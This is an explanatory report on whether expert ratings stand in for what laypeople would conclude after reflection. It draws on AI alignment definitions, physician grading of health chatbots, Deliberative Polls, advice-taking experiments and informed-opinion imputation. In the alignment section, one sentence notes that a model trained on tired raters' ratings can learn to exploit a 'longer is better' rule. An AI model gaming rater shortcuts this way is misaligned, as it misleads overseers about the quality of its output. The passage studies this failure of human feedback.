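# Do Expert Judgments Predict What Laypeople Conclude After Extended Reflection?

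## What does the question mean, and how could it be tested?

Expert judgment often serves as a substitute for the opinion ordinary people would form if they had the time and knowledge to study a question properly. Officials use it this way when they set safety rules, as do AI developers when they ask specialists to grade a model's output. Whether it is a good substitute is an empirical question, and the evidence comes from opinion polls, jury trials, forecasting contests and, more recently, experiments in which people supervise AI.

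Medical advice is one example. More than 230 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each week, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), and a network of more than 260 physicians helps the company define a good answer. By June 2026 the physicians had reviewed over 700,000 example responses, and their comments had become scoring rules for the company's models. OpenAI also asked physicians to write their own answers to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but without AI. A separate panel of physicians rated the answers of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Instant, released that May, above the physicians' answers on criteria that included accuracy, completeness and helpfulness for health decisions.

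Whether a drug dose is right doesn't depend on the patient's opinion, but the helpfulness of an answer depends partly on what the person asking cares about. Those concerns affect how frankly the answer should state bad odds, or how hard it should push someone toward an emergency room. OpenAI describes no step in which patients study a case and then rank the answers themselves. A developer who uses the physicians' scores to measure what patients would endorse if they understood the matter is assuming that patients would then rank the answers as the physicians do.

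Existing comparisons of clinicians and laypeople come close to testing that assumption but don't test it. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2024) collected AI and clinician replies to 59 patient messages. Six clinicians scored the replies for information quality and empathy, and 30 volunteers from a research registry scored a selection of them for satisfaction. The volunteers preferred the AI's replies, by 3.96 to 3.05 on a five-point scale. They were most satisfied with its answers on cardiology, while the clinicians rated its answers on endocrinology highest for quality and empathy. That mismatch is weak evidence of a real disagreement, because the volunteers' scores for the two specialties differed by only 0.09 points, less than the standard error of either, and being satisfied with a reply is not the same as judging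 it good. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (2026), a meta-analysis, found that patients, clinicians and third parties mostly agreed that chatbots equal or surpass physicians in empathy. The lay raters in these two works did not spend days learning about the medicine first.

### The target in alignment research

Alignment, in AI research, means making AI systems reliably do what people want. The hard part is deciding which of a person's answers counts as what the person wants. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, start from a simple scheme in which researchers ask people many questions about which action or outcome is better, train a model on the answers, and have the AI act accordingly. They then explain why the answers will often be wrong. People have cognitive biases, and ethical biases such as favoring their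 own group. They may lack the knowledge to judge, for example, whether an injury amounts to malpractice, which depends on details of both medicine and law. Other questions, such as how to design the best transit system, require more thinking than a person can do in a short time. Some answers also depend on the norms of a person's community, such as how much money a player ought to return in a trust game, so an expert from elsewhere could get them wrong.

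Irving and Askell define alignment by imagining a person without these limits, who has all the knowledge in the world, can think for as long as necessary, and has had their biases pointed out in a way that helps avoid them. Alignment could mean "the answer they give then, after these limitations have been removed". Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets a similar standard for human feedback on the output of a system more capable than its supervisors. The feedback should be as good as that of a person who understood all the system's reasons for the output and had unlimited ability to reflect. Ordinary raters fall short of this in ways they would not endorse on reflection. For instance, a tired rater may rely on the rule that longer answers are better, and a model trained on the ratings can learn to exploit that rule.

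No developer can collect the answer that either definition describes, so a cheap stand-in is attractive. Irving and Askell touch on the choice of stand-in when they discuss how to find good human judges for debates between AI systems. They suggest comparing a candidate's verdicts with those of people who had more time to think, or with known expert judgment, but caution that domain expertise may be quite different from skill at judging a debate. If experts usually reach the same verdicts as people who had more time to think, an overseer can save money by using the experts. Otherwise, an overseer who uses them is aligning the AI to something other than the stated target.

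Philosophers call the state that Irving and Askell have in mind reflective equilibrium. The term is John Rawls's, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes the method behind it. A person starts from judgments about what is right, looks for general principles that would explain them, and revises judgments or principles until they fit together. In the narrow version the person only tidies up existing opinions. The wide version, which Rawls favored, requires the person to weigh every plausible set of principles and all the relevant arguments, and the entry calls it "impossibly demanding"; Rawls himself doubted that anyone could complete it. Irving and Askell also concede that the concept may not be well defined for real human beings. (Whether reflection has a single endpoint at all is a separate dispute.)

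Rawls admitted into the process only judgments that people make when they have the ability, opportunity and desire to decide rightly. They must be reasonably well informed, not frightened or upset, and have nothing to gain or lose by the result. An expert panel is clearly better informed than laypeople. The condition about gain and loss makes sense for questions of justice but fits the medical case badly, because the patient's stake in the result is a reason to ask the patient.

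Coherent extrapolated volition is an older and more ambitious version of the same idea. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together, wherever those improved wishes agree. In his basic example, Fred asks for box A because he guesses that it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present Fred. At short distance, Fred would agree as soon as he heard the explanation. At medium distance, he would need long education and argument, and at long distance he would find the conclusion incomprehensible. Yudkowsky sets a strict limit for human beings who act on each other's behalf. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, they must accept his decision,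 because people extrapolate unreliably and are too eager to interfere in other people's lives for their own good. A physician who overrules an informed patient by appealing to what the patient would "really" want violates this limit.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who defends expert ratings as a stand-in could be making any of three claims. To keep them apart, suppose that the question is whether a chatbot should send users with a certain symptom straight to a doctor, and that the answer is the percentage who say yes. Four quantities matter:

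- the initial lay judgment (L0), which non-experts give before any study;
- the considered lay judgment (L1), which the same people give after receiving information, time and usually a chance to discuss;
- the expert verdict (E), the experts' own answer to the question;
- the expert forecast (F), the experts' prediction of L1.

The matching claim is that E is close to L1. The forecasting claim is that F is close to L1. The movement claim is that lay opinion moves from L0 toward E. Each can be true while the other two are false, as these invented figures show.

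| Situation | L0 | L1 | E | F | Claim that holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public agreed with the experts all along, and the experts underrate the public | 80% | 80% | 80% | 60% | Matching |
| The experts hold an unusual view and know that study will not spread it | 40% | 40% | 80% | 40% | Forecasting |
| Study brings the public part of the way, and the experts expected it to come all the way | 40% | 55% | 80% | 80% | Movement |

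The claims also justify different practices. A developer can use the physicians' scores as they stand only if matching holds. If only forecasting holds, the developer should instead ask the same physicians which answer patients would prefer after studying the case. If only movement holds, the developer knows in which direction to adjust the results of a patient survey, but not how far.

Movement toward an expert's view has another weakness as evidence, because people can move without having considered anything. In a common type of experiment, a person makes a numerical estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and may then revise. In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) pooled such experiments and found that people's revisions depended on what the researchers had told them about the adviser's quality. They also report that the advice's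 actual accuracy made no independent difference, but this finding is tentative because they could code accuracy for only 35% of their results and left it out of the combined analysis. When citizens hear from speakers whom the organizers present as authorities, some of the shift toward those speakers may therefore be deference, which a developer cannot count as support when trying to learn what people would conclude on the merits.

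### Experts, laypeople and the length of reflection

"Expert" usually means a person with training or a professional record in the subject of the question, such as the licensed clinicians in the study by Kim and colleagues. A cardiologist is an expert on chest pain but a layperson on nuclear waste, and even on chest pain has no special training in how much risk another person should accept for the sake of convenience. Laypeople are everyone else, but studies recruit them in different ways. Volunteers from a research registry may resemble neither the general public nor the patients who wrote the messages, and Kim and colleagues list the difference from the patients among their study's limitations.

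Reflection varies even more between studies. In the advice experiments, it can last a few minutes, with no discussion and only a number as advice, without reasons. A Deliberative Poll surveys a random sample of people before and after they read briefing materials, discuss the issue in small groups and question experts. A citizens' assembly is a randomly selected group that hears evidence, deliberates over days or months and issues recommendations. The OECD's *Innovative citizen participation and new democratic institutions* advises that participants meet in person for at least four full days to produce informed recommendations. Among processes that lasted at least one day, the OECD found an average of 3.7 full days, spread over 6.6 weeks. Citizens' juries and panels, the most common kind, averaged 4.1 days over five weeks.

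Four days is much more thought than most people give to a public question, but far less than Irving and Askell's arbitrarily long time. Any measured L1 is therefore one point in a process of reflection that nobody has observed to its end. Experts might miss the public's view on day four but match the view that the same people would reach after a year. They might also match on day four and then stop matching as participants come across better objections. Evidence from deliberation bears on the ideal only to the extent that further reflection would continue in the same direction or change little.

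Cailloux and Meinard (2019), in *A formal framework for deliberated judgment*, try to define full reflection in terms of arguments instead of hours spent reflecting. They consider a person, a set of propositions and all the arguments that bear on them. An argument is decisive for this person if no other argument would ever defeat it in the person's own eyes, whatever the person's mood or state of knowledge. The deliberated judgment consists of every proposition supported by at least one decisive argument. For example, suppose someone expects rain because the weather service predicts it. He accepts the objection that forecasts are often wrong, and then accepts the reply that they are right more often than wrong. If nothing would defeat an argument that combines the prediction with the reply, "it will rain" belongs to his deliberated judgment, even if he would have denied it with only the objection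 in mind.

Nobody can observe a deliberated judgment directly, since the person would have to pass through every possible state of mind. But an analyst can build a model of the person's conclusions and test it by asking the person whether one argument defeats another. The model passes if it provides a reply the person accepts to every counterargument the person accepts, and to any argument for a proposition it leaves out. Cailloux and Meinard prove that a model which passes matches the deliberated judgment exactly, under certain conditions. These include that a person wavers over whether argument A defeats argument B only if some further argument can defeat A, and that chains of rebuttal end. People will often violate the first condition, because a change of mood can make someone waver. An analyst also never knows all the arguments. Still, the procedure suggests a stricter test of an expert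 verdict than a vote after a weekend of discussion. Laypeople would hear the experts' reasons and the strongest objections, and the verdict would pass only if they judged that the reasons withstood the objections.

### The movement ratio

For studies that do measure opinion before and after, a single ratio captures how far the laypeople traveled toward the experts:

g = (L1 − L0) / (E − L0)

The numerator is the change in lay opinion, and the denominator is the initial gap between lay and expert opinion. The ratio is 0 if laypeople did not move, 1 if they reached the expert view, negative if they moved away from it, and greater than 1 if they moved past it.

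The ratio g also determines whether the expert verdict or the initial poll better predicts L1. If D is the initial distance, E − L0, then the initial poll differs from L1 by |L1 − L0| = |g| × |D|, and the expert verdict differs from L1 by |E − L1| = |1 − g| × |D|. The expert verdict is therefore the better predictor when |1 − g| < |g|. Squaring both sides gives 1 − 2g + g² < g², so g > 1/2, which means laypeople must move more than halfway from their initial opinion to the experts'.

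In the table's last row, L0 is 40%, L1 is 55% and E is 80%. The laypeople moved 15 points over an initial distance of 40, so g = 15/40 = 0.375. A newspaper could truthfully report that informed citizens had moved closer to the experts. Yet the ordinary poll would have predicted the outcome better than the expert verdict, with an error of 15 points rather than 25. An expert forecast, F, anywhere between 40% and 70% would have been more accurate than either. Experts could therefore have made a useful prediction if they expected only modest movement, even though their own verdict was 80%.

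The same threshold applies across many questions. The expert verdicts have a lower total squared error than the initial polls when the average of g, with each question weighted by the square of its initial distance D, exceeds 1/2. This weighting is sensible because g is unstable when D is small. If experts and the public start 4 points apart and the public moves 3 points, g is 0.75, but it means almost nothing because sampling error could easily produce a change that small. When D is zero, as in the first row of the table, g is undefined.

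Psychologists have long used this ratio, which they call the "weight of advice." *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* gives the example of a person who guesses that the flight from Paris to Amsterdam covers 400 km, sees advice of 500 km and settles on 450, for a weight of 0.5. Across 129 data sets and 17,296 participants, Bailey and colleagues found a mean weight of 0.39. The mean was 0.48 when the researchers described the adviser in a way that suggested high quality, or 0.41 after a correction for studies that may have gone unpublished. When people had no particular information about the adviser's quality, they moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with a definite answer and 55% on subjective or uncertain matters, the only kind of case clearly above 50%.

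These figures don't measure the effect of deliberation, since the participants saw a number and heard no reasons. They do make it unsafe to assume that g will exceed 1/2 merely because people respect expertise. Bailey and colleagues also mention 1/2, as the rational weight to give an adviser. Their reason is that averaging two imperfect estimates tends to reduce error, whereas the threshold for prediction doesn't depend on who is right.

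Research on considered judgment should avoid some of the measurement practices used in advice studies. Experimenters usually record a move away from the advice as zero, which, as Bailey and colleagues point out, raises the average. This also hides informed laypeople who moved away from the experts, whom an overseer would especially want to know about. Experimenters also tend to reduce values above 1, which mean that someone moved past the advice, to 1, although *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* reports this in only about 6% of cases. Averages can also hide differences between people, a problem that *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) discusses for advice-taking. A mean of 0.4 could come from a group in which everyone moved 40% of the way to the advice, or from one in which 40% of people adopted it fully and the rest ignored it.

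### Kappa

The movement ratio suits questions where one can compare averages or percentages. Where two judges sort the same items into categories, such as acceptable and unacceptable answers, the usual measure is Cohen's kappa, the share of possible agreement beyond chance that the judges actually achieve:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Here Po is the observed rate of agreement and Pe is the rate expected by chance (*Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*, 2025). The statistic is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

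Suppose a physician and a patient who has studied the subject each approve 90 of 100 chatbot answers, and they agree on 86 of the 100. Two people who each approved 90% at random would agree on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is 0.04/0.18, or about 0.22. If each had approved only half of the answers, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 86% would give a kappa of 0.72. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (2025) warns against comparing kappas across studies because kappa depends on how common each category is. It is safer to compare kappas within one set of items, for instance to test whether informed patients agree more with physicians than with uninformed patients.

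### Why the initial poll is the benchmark

Any test of expert judgment needs that last comparison. Experts and informed laypeople will agree on many questions because nearly everyone agrees on them, and across a long list of questions their answers can correlate strongly even if expertise adds no predictive value. For example, if expert verdicts came within 10 points of considered lay opinion on average, but an ordinary survey taken before anyone had studied the questions came within 6, the survey would be the better predictor.

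One standard check on weather forecasters' skill is to compare their predictions with the assumption that tomorrow's weather will be the same as today's. An initial poll of laypeople can serve as a similar baseline, since using it as a forecast assumes that reflection will change nothing. A poll is also cheaper than consulting experts. Kim and colleagues obtained 408 satisfaction ratings from 30 volunteers, whereas OpenAI maintains a network of physicians in 60 countries. The physicians' work can measure factual accuracy without being compared with a poll, but as a measure of what patients would endorse on reflection, it is worth the extra cost only if it comes closer to patients' considered judgment than their first answers do.

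An initial poll of laypeople is an easier benchmark to beat on some questions than on others. When laypeople have little opinion, as on the choice between two unfamiliar drugs, their first answers may be close to guesses and likely to change, which leaves an expert verdict much room to improve on them. But the poll may already be near the considered judgment when people hold settled views about their own lives, and experts can easily do worse.

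## How far does deliberation change what laypeople think, and can the change be predicted?

Whether expert verdicts can improve on an initial poll depends first on how much deliberation changes laypeople's views. Deliberative Polls, developed by the Stanford political scientist James Fishkin, measure that change directly. Organizers have used them on subjects from airport expansion to AI agents.

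### The procedure

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes America in One Room, a large and well-documented deliberation held in Dallas in September 2019. A survey organization recruited a random sample of 526 registered voters, stratified to resemble the electorate. Before seeing any material, the voters rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor). They then received a briefing with the strongest arguments for and against each proposal, which a nonpartisan committee and experts with opposing views had checked.

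Over a long weekend at a hotel, participants discussed the economy, immigration, health care, the environment and foreign policy in moderated groups of about 13. The organizers assigned people to groups at random so that most would meet views unlike their own. These sessions alternated with plenary sessions, where panels of experts who disagreed with each other answered questions the groups had agreed to ask. Before going home, participants confidentially filled in the same questionnaire again. They never had to vote as a group or reach a joint decision.

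A separate sample of 844 voters answered both questionnaires without the briefing or the discussions. This control group is necessary because opinion can also shift with the news, or because people answer the same questions twice. Europolis, a three-day poll held near Brussels in 2009, brought together 348 citizens from across the European Union. Between April and August, participants moved 0.45 points on a 0–10 scale toward fighting climate change even at some cost to the economy. Its control group moved 0.24 points in the same direction, leaving 0.21 points attributable to the event. Sanders (2012), in *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment*, estimates the effect at 0.37 points after adjusting for initial opinion, education, ideology and other differences between the two groups.

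But a control group can't show how the people who decline to attend would have reacted. *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, by Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, reports on a poll around New Haven, Connecticut, in which 1,032 people gave an initial interview and 133 attended the weekend discussions. People willing to spend a weekend talking about property taxes may also be unusually willing to change their minds.

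### How far opinion moves

The clearest figures from America in One Room cover the 26 proposals that most sharply divided Republicans from Democrats. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) combined each participant's answers into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

| Issue | Before | After the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
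| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |

The average shift over the weekend, regardless of direction, was about 0.6 points, or 6% of the scale. A forecaster who assumed no change would have been off by more than a point on immigration but by almost nothing on the environment. One who assumed that informed people become more liberal would have been wrong about the economy, where opinion moved to the right.

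Opinions on some individual proposals changed much more than these averages. Republicans moved by as much as 40 percentage points on the most hardline immigration proposals, as did Democrats on the most ambitious redistribution plans. The two parties' average positions drew closer on 20 of the 26 proposals.

Other polls have found smaller shifts. Boulianne, Loptson and Kahane (2018), in *Citizen Panels and Opinion Polls*, cite shifts of 3 to 6 percentage points in a British poll on crime and of mostly 1 to 4 points in a Europe-wide poll on social and economic policy. When opinions shift this little, it is hard to predict the final results more accurately than the initial poll does.

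Experts might find it easier to predict how deliberation changes views on AI, because many people have barely thought about how to govern it. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2023 forum on generative AI that Meta organized with Stanford, the share of participants' answers that were "no opinion" fell from 9.2% to 5.9%, while the control group's rate stayed at about 8%. A later forum, in November 2025, asked 503 people in the United States and India about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Participants supported agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for risky medical or financial ones, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026). Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* adds that in deliberation they were open to the riskier uses if there were safeguards,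 such as requiring the user to approve an action before the agent completes it. Experts who had to predict a plain yes or no would have missed this condition.

Polls on AI can also be too small to detect modest shifts. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll on a Colorado law that regulates decision-making algorithms in areas such as employment, health care and housing. The poll had 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. A percentage based on 52 people has a margin of error of about 14 points. Comparing the same people before and after deliberation is more precise, but a shift of 3 or 4 points could still easily be due to chance.

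### What causes the change

Some of the change happens before participants start talking. Europolis participants answered questions in April, again when they arrived in late May, and again as they left. On all four of the immigration and climate measures that Sanders reports, more than half of the change between April and the end of the event had happened by the time they arrived. By then they had received briefing materials and knew they would soon discuss the issues with strangers. Sanders had no May interviews with the control group, so the campaign for that June's European elections may explain part of the early change.

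The political theorists Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer found something similar in an Australian citizens' jury about a road through a rainforest. The jurors' views changed more while they were taking in information than during the formal discussion that followed. Goodin and Niemeyer concluded that much of deliberation is private reflection, which people may do because they expect a discussion. If so, researchers might be able to obtain some considered judgments without paying to bring people together.

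Fishkin and his coauthors disagree. They write that when Deliberative Polls have separated the components, people who only received information changed little or not at all, citing the New Haven poll. That poll's results were more mixed. Half of its small groups discussed a local airport first and half discussed whether towns should share tax revenue, and everyone answered the questionnaire before switching topics. Both halves had received the same briefing and the same opportunity to talk at home, so a difference in their views on the airport would be due to the formal session about it. Farrar and colleagues found that the formal sessions explained much of the change on one issue but not on the other. They suggest that formal deliberation has larger effects on less prominent issues, which is plausible but hard to establish from two cases.

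The arguments participants make to each other during deliberation seem to affect their opinions. In *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*, Westwood (2015) studied 15 groups that met by voice chat before the 2004 US presidential primaries. Coders recorded who addressed whom and how well each statement was justified. Participants' opinions moved 0.21 to 0.34 points in the liberal direction on a five-point scale for each justified argument they received from a more liberal peer. Each justified argument from a more conservative peer was associated with a smaller move in the conservative direction, of 0.06 to 0.10 points, on three of the four issues. These correlations don't prove persuasion, because people who were already wavering may have attracted more of these arguments.

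Westwood found almost no connection between learning facts and changing one's mind. But in earlier Deliberative Polls, according to Farrar and colleagues, the participants who knew most at the end tended to have changed their minds most. Westwood's explanation is that most polls concern obscure questions on which people form opinions as they learn, whereas his participants discussed the Iraq war and free trade, on which many already held strong views.

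Goyal and colleagues used a language model to code 6,232 statements from 116 online groups of American students and others at 38 colleges and universities. The model scored each statement as opposing (0), neutral (1) or supporting (2) the proposal under discussion. When a group's average score was one unit higher, its opinion shifted 1.6 points further toward the proposal on a 0–10 scale. Among members who hadn't spoken on that proposal, the difference was 1.19 points. The association was stronger in groups that justified their statements more, but introducing new ideas made no detectable difference. Justification meant giving examples or anecdotes, which can persuade people even when they are unrepresentative. The statements may also have expressed changes of mind that had already happened.

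The same work introduces a measure of "opinion mixing," which tracks how much deliberation changes the order of participants' opinions, as opposed to shifting everyone in the same direction. It compares every pair of participants and checks whether the one who was more favorable at first is still more favorable at the end. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that reverse, so a lower τ means more mixing. In the 2023 forum on generative AI, the median τ was 0.327 for participants and 0.385 for the control group, which means that about 66% of pairs kept their order after deliberation, compared with 69% in the control group, who only answered the survey twice. Deliberation increased mixing on 93% of the questions, but only slightly. Because about three in ten pairs reversed even without deliberation, individual answers are too unstable for a forecaster to aim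 to predict which people will change their minds, and the group's average is a better target.

In *We dropped the expert Q&A from half our workshops. It barely mattered*, the British research foundation Nesta reports randomly assigning 280 people to 36 workshops on AI in public services. Half of the workshops included a question session with an independent AI expert. Attitudes shifted by 0.39 points on a five-point scale with or without the session, and participants rated the quality of the deliberation equally highly.

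Experts may still have influenced participants through the nine short videos that everyone watched. Experts had helped to make the videos, which already answered many of the participants' questions because Nesta had researched in advance what they would want to ask. Participants without an expert in the room therefore still received most of the expertise. The experiment also involved only one expert on one topic, was perhaps too small to detect a modest effect, and didn't test whether participants ended up better informed. Still, it suggests that whoever selects the evidence may shape laypeople's considered judgments more than whoever answers questions about it.

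Sanders tested five explanations for the changes in Europolis: an unusual sample, gains in knowledge, the quality of the discussion, pressure to conform, and the influence of experts, politicians and other sources of argument. None of them explained the changes in every attitude he measured. So there is still no theory that predicts which way a new group will move and how far.

### Do groups distort their members' opinions?

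If people changed their answers mainly to fit in, a poll taken after discussion would be a poor guide to what they would conclude on reflection. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022) call the attitude a person would hold after unlimited reflection a "full-consideration" attitude. Nobody can observe this attitude, so they looked for three patterns that social pressure should produce. Members of a group might converge on one view (homogenization), the group might move further toward the side it already favored (polarization), or it might adopt the initial views of its more advantaged members (domination).

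One study examined 2,601 cases of one group discussing one issue, across 21 Deliberative Polls. It found little tendency for groups to converge, become more extreme or move toward the views of their more advantaged members. With opinions scaled from 0 to 1, the standard deviation within a group shrank by an average of 0.013, slightly less than the decline of about 0.015 that would result if two members of a group of 20 each moved 0.1 toward the average. Groups became more extreme in only 45% of cases. They moved toward the initial views of men, the better educated or the better off slightly less than half the time.

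Goyal and colleagues found that deliberation brought opinions closer together on some questions and further apart on others. In a 2022 forum on the metaverse with 6,342 participants, deliberation increased the variance of opinion on 39% of questions and reduced it on the rest, while the control group converged slightly on nearly all questions. In the 2023 forum on AI, variance fell on 91% of questions. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) reports that in the AI forum, people who had used ChatGPT and people who hadn't generally moved toward each other's views.

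This evidence is good reason to doubt that conformity drives the results of Deliberative Polls, but it is weaker evidence that participants weigh arguments well, because people who changed their answers haphazardly would also show few signs of homogenization or domination. None of Luskin and colleagues' three measures captures movement toward the views of the experts on the panels, which is the kind of deference that would matter most when comparing laypeople with experts.

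The findings may also not extend to groups that have to produce a joint recommendation. Boulianne and colleagues cite a Finnish experiment on energy policy in which participants who wrote a common statement changed their opinions significantly, while those who only voted did not. A citizens' assembly is more like the groups that wrote a common statement than a Deliberative Poll is.

### Do the changes last?

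In Europolis the changes mostly lasted, at least for two months. Participants' support for action on climate change had slipped from 6.65 to 6.32 by August but was still above its April level of 5.87, and their attitudes toward immigrants had continued to grow more favorable. In America in One Room, opinions on immigration, foreign policy and the economy had moved most of the way back toward their starting point after ten months (see table), and the long-term effect appears to vanish when participants are compared with the control group. However, participants voted differently from the control group a year later, which Fishkin and colleagues attribute mainly to greater political engagement.

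They argue that the reversal doesn't matter for public consultation, because the purpose is to learn what people think while the arguments are fresh. Afterward, memories fade and people go back to their usual friends and news sources. This is a fair defense if participants forgot the reasons that had persuaded them. But if they met stronger counterarguments during the 2020 election campaign, their later answers would be the more considered ones. Follow-up surveys of opinion alone can't distinguish these possibilities, so it would help to also ask people whether they still remember the arguments and whether they have since found answers to them.

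Longer deliberation may produce more durable change, though the evidence is thin. Boulianne and colleagues followed a panel of residents of Edmonton, Canada, who spent 42 hours over six Saturdays deliberating on energy and climate policy. Opinion changed in two of five policy areas, and both changes persisted six months later, whereas the few earlier studies of shorter events had found little lasting change. Only 55 people completed the panel. They began more enthusiastic about many of the policies than residents in general, and in three areas they moved closer to the results of an ordinary opinion poll. For those policies, a citywide survey would have predicted the panel's conclusions better than the panelists' own first answers.

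A later public vote can't show whether a Deliberative Poll was right, because most voters haven't deliberated. In 1999, Australia held a referendum on replacing the Queen with a president chosen by Parliament. Weeks before the vote, participants in a Deliberative Poll came to believe the proposal would increase the country's independence, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab. Australians then rejected it by 55% to 45%.

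### Predicting informed opinion from an ordinary survey

Political scientists have a way to estimate considered opinion that requires neither a weekend of discussion nor a panel of experts. Informed-opinion imputation uses the differences between well-informed and poorly informed people in a single survey to predict what everyone would think if they were well informed. Larry Bartels applied it to presidential elections in 1996, and Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, applied it to policy questions from two American election surveys. It has four steps:

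1. Ask a random sample for their opinions, their demographic characteristics and the answers to a factual quiz.
2. Fit a regression that predicts opinion from quiz score, demographics and the interactions between them.
3. Replace everyone's quiz score with the maximum, leaving their other characteristics as they are.
4. Use the regression to predict each person's opinion with the new score, and average the predictions.

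For a yes-or-no question, the regression in step 2 can take this form:

logit(pᵢ) = a + b·kᵢ + c·xᵢ + d·kᵢ·xᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that person i supports the proposal, kᵢ is the person's quiz score from 0 to 1, and xᵢ stands for demographic characteristics. The logit keeps predicted probabilities between 0 and 1. The last term allows the effect of knowledge to vary with demographic characteristics. Step 3 sets kᵢ to 1 for everyone.

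An invented example shows why the method needs that last term. Suppose half the public rents and half owns a home, and a survey asks about a plan to build more housing. Support among renters rises from 50% at the lowest quiz score to 80% at the highest, while support among owners falls from 50% to 30%. Most people score somewhere in between, and the raw poll shows 65% support among renters and 35% among owners, or 50% overall. The imputed figure is the average of 80% and 30%, which is 55%. Polling only the best-informed people would give the wrong answer, because the result would also depend on which groups tend to be informed. If three-quarters of the best-informed people were owners, the result would be 42.5%.

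Althaus found that low and uneven knowledge can distort polls considerably. The public appeared more progressive on some issues, and more conservative on others, than it would have if everyone were equally well informed. But his estimates were simulations, and he had no deliberating public to compare them with.

Sturgis (2003), in *Knowledge and collective preferences*, compared imputation with a Deliberative Poll on the same sample of respondents. The two methods gave broadly similar estimates. In both, knowledge strongly affected individuals' opinions, but people moved in opposite directions, so the changes largely canceled out. The net effect was modest on most issues but substantial on a significant minority of them.

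This is the best evidence that considered opinion is partly predictable without consulting experts. Imputation needs only an initial poll with a quiz attached, so anyone who proposes to use expert verdicts should check that they outperform it. But where deliberation changes little, two estimates will be "broadly similar" because both are close to the initial poll. A more demanding test is whether imputation comes closer to deliberated opinion than the initial poll does on the minority of issues where opinion moves substantially.

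The method's main weakness is that knowledgeable people may differ from others in ways the survey didn't measure. Someone may know a great deal about farm subsidies because her family receives them. If the survey had no question about that, the regression would attribute her support for subsidies to her knowledge, and would predict that other people of her age and education would support them too if they knew as much. A longer questionnaire could include that question, but curiosity, trust in institutions and the sources from which people learned their facts are harder to measure. Opinions can also lead to knowledge, since people who already hold a strong opinion have more reason to read about the subject.

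In Westwood's study, participants' opinions changed with the arguments they heard, whether or not they learned any facts. This casts further doubt on imputation, which assumes that opinion changes with knowledge. A quiz score might still roughly indicate how many arguments a person has encountered, but it would then predict poorly on new subjects such as AI agents, where even people who know the facts may not have heard the main arguments.

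## After deliberating, do laypeople agree with experts?

Laypeople can change their minds a great deal without coming any closer to the experts, so researchers have to ask both groups the same questions to see whether they agree. Few have done so with laypeople who had time to study. Most of this work concerns risk, because governments can't control every hazard at once and want to know whether the public would set the same priorities as government specialists.

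### Food hazards and ecological sites

Siegrist, Hübner and Hartmann (2018), in *Risk Prioritization in the Food Domain Using Deliberative and Survey Methods*, asked laypeople and experts to rank 28 hazards from food and everyday items in order of priority. According to *Food Risk Prioritization*, a conference summary of the experiment, 92 laypeople and 14 experts read a detailed description of each hazard before ranking them. Each group of about 15 then discussed its average ranking, and the participants ranked the hazards again. Another 118 laypeople ranked the same hazards in a survey without reading the descriptions.

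Laypeople and experts differed significantly on 18 of the 28 hazards. Chance alone would usually produce only one or two such differences at the conventional 5% threshold. Laypeople gave higher priority than experts to pesticides, genetically modified food and genetically modified animal feed. Experts gave higher priority to bacterial contamination, food allergens, sensitizing substances in cosmetics and banned substances in tattoo ink.

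Neither the descriptions nor the discussion seems to have changed lay opinion much. Lay rankings before and after the discussion were highly correlated, as were the rankings of informed laypeople and those who had read nothing. If the descriptions had moved laypeople to the experts' view, the informed and uninformed rankings should have differed on many of the 18 disputed hazards. Correlations can be high even if opinion shifts a lot on a few hazards, so they don't give an exact movement ratio (g, the share of the initial distance to the experts that laypeople cover). But they suggest that g was low for most of the disputed hazards, and that a cheap survey of uninformed laypeople would have predicted the informed ranking better than the experts' ranking. A longer process in which laypeople could question the experts might have changed lay opinion more.

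An older experiment had the opposite result. In *What Level of Information Enables the Public to Act Like Experts*, Kenyon and Edwards-Jones (1998) had ecologists evaluate four sites. They then asked members of the public how much they would pay to protect the same sites, a survey technique called contingent valuation. Different groups of respondents received different sets of information, six in all. Those who had photographs, text and ecological data ranked the sites in the same order as the ecologists.

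This match is weaker evidence than it looks. Four sites have only 24 possible orderings, so a group that ranked them at random would agree with the ecologists about 4% of the time, and at least one of six such groups would agree about 22% of the time. The ecological data may also have shown respondents which features ecologists value, in which case respondents were partly applying the ecologists' own criteria. Still, people who can't tell a rare habitat from a common one have little basis for an opinion, and the data plausibly gave respondents the knowledge they lacked.

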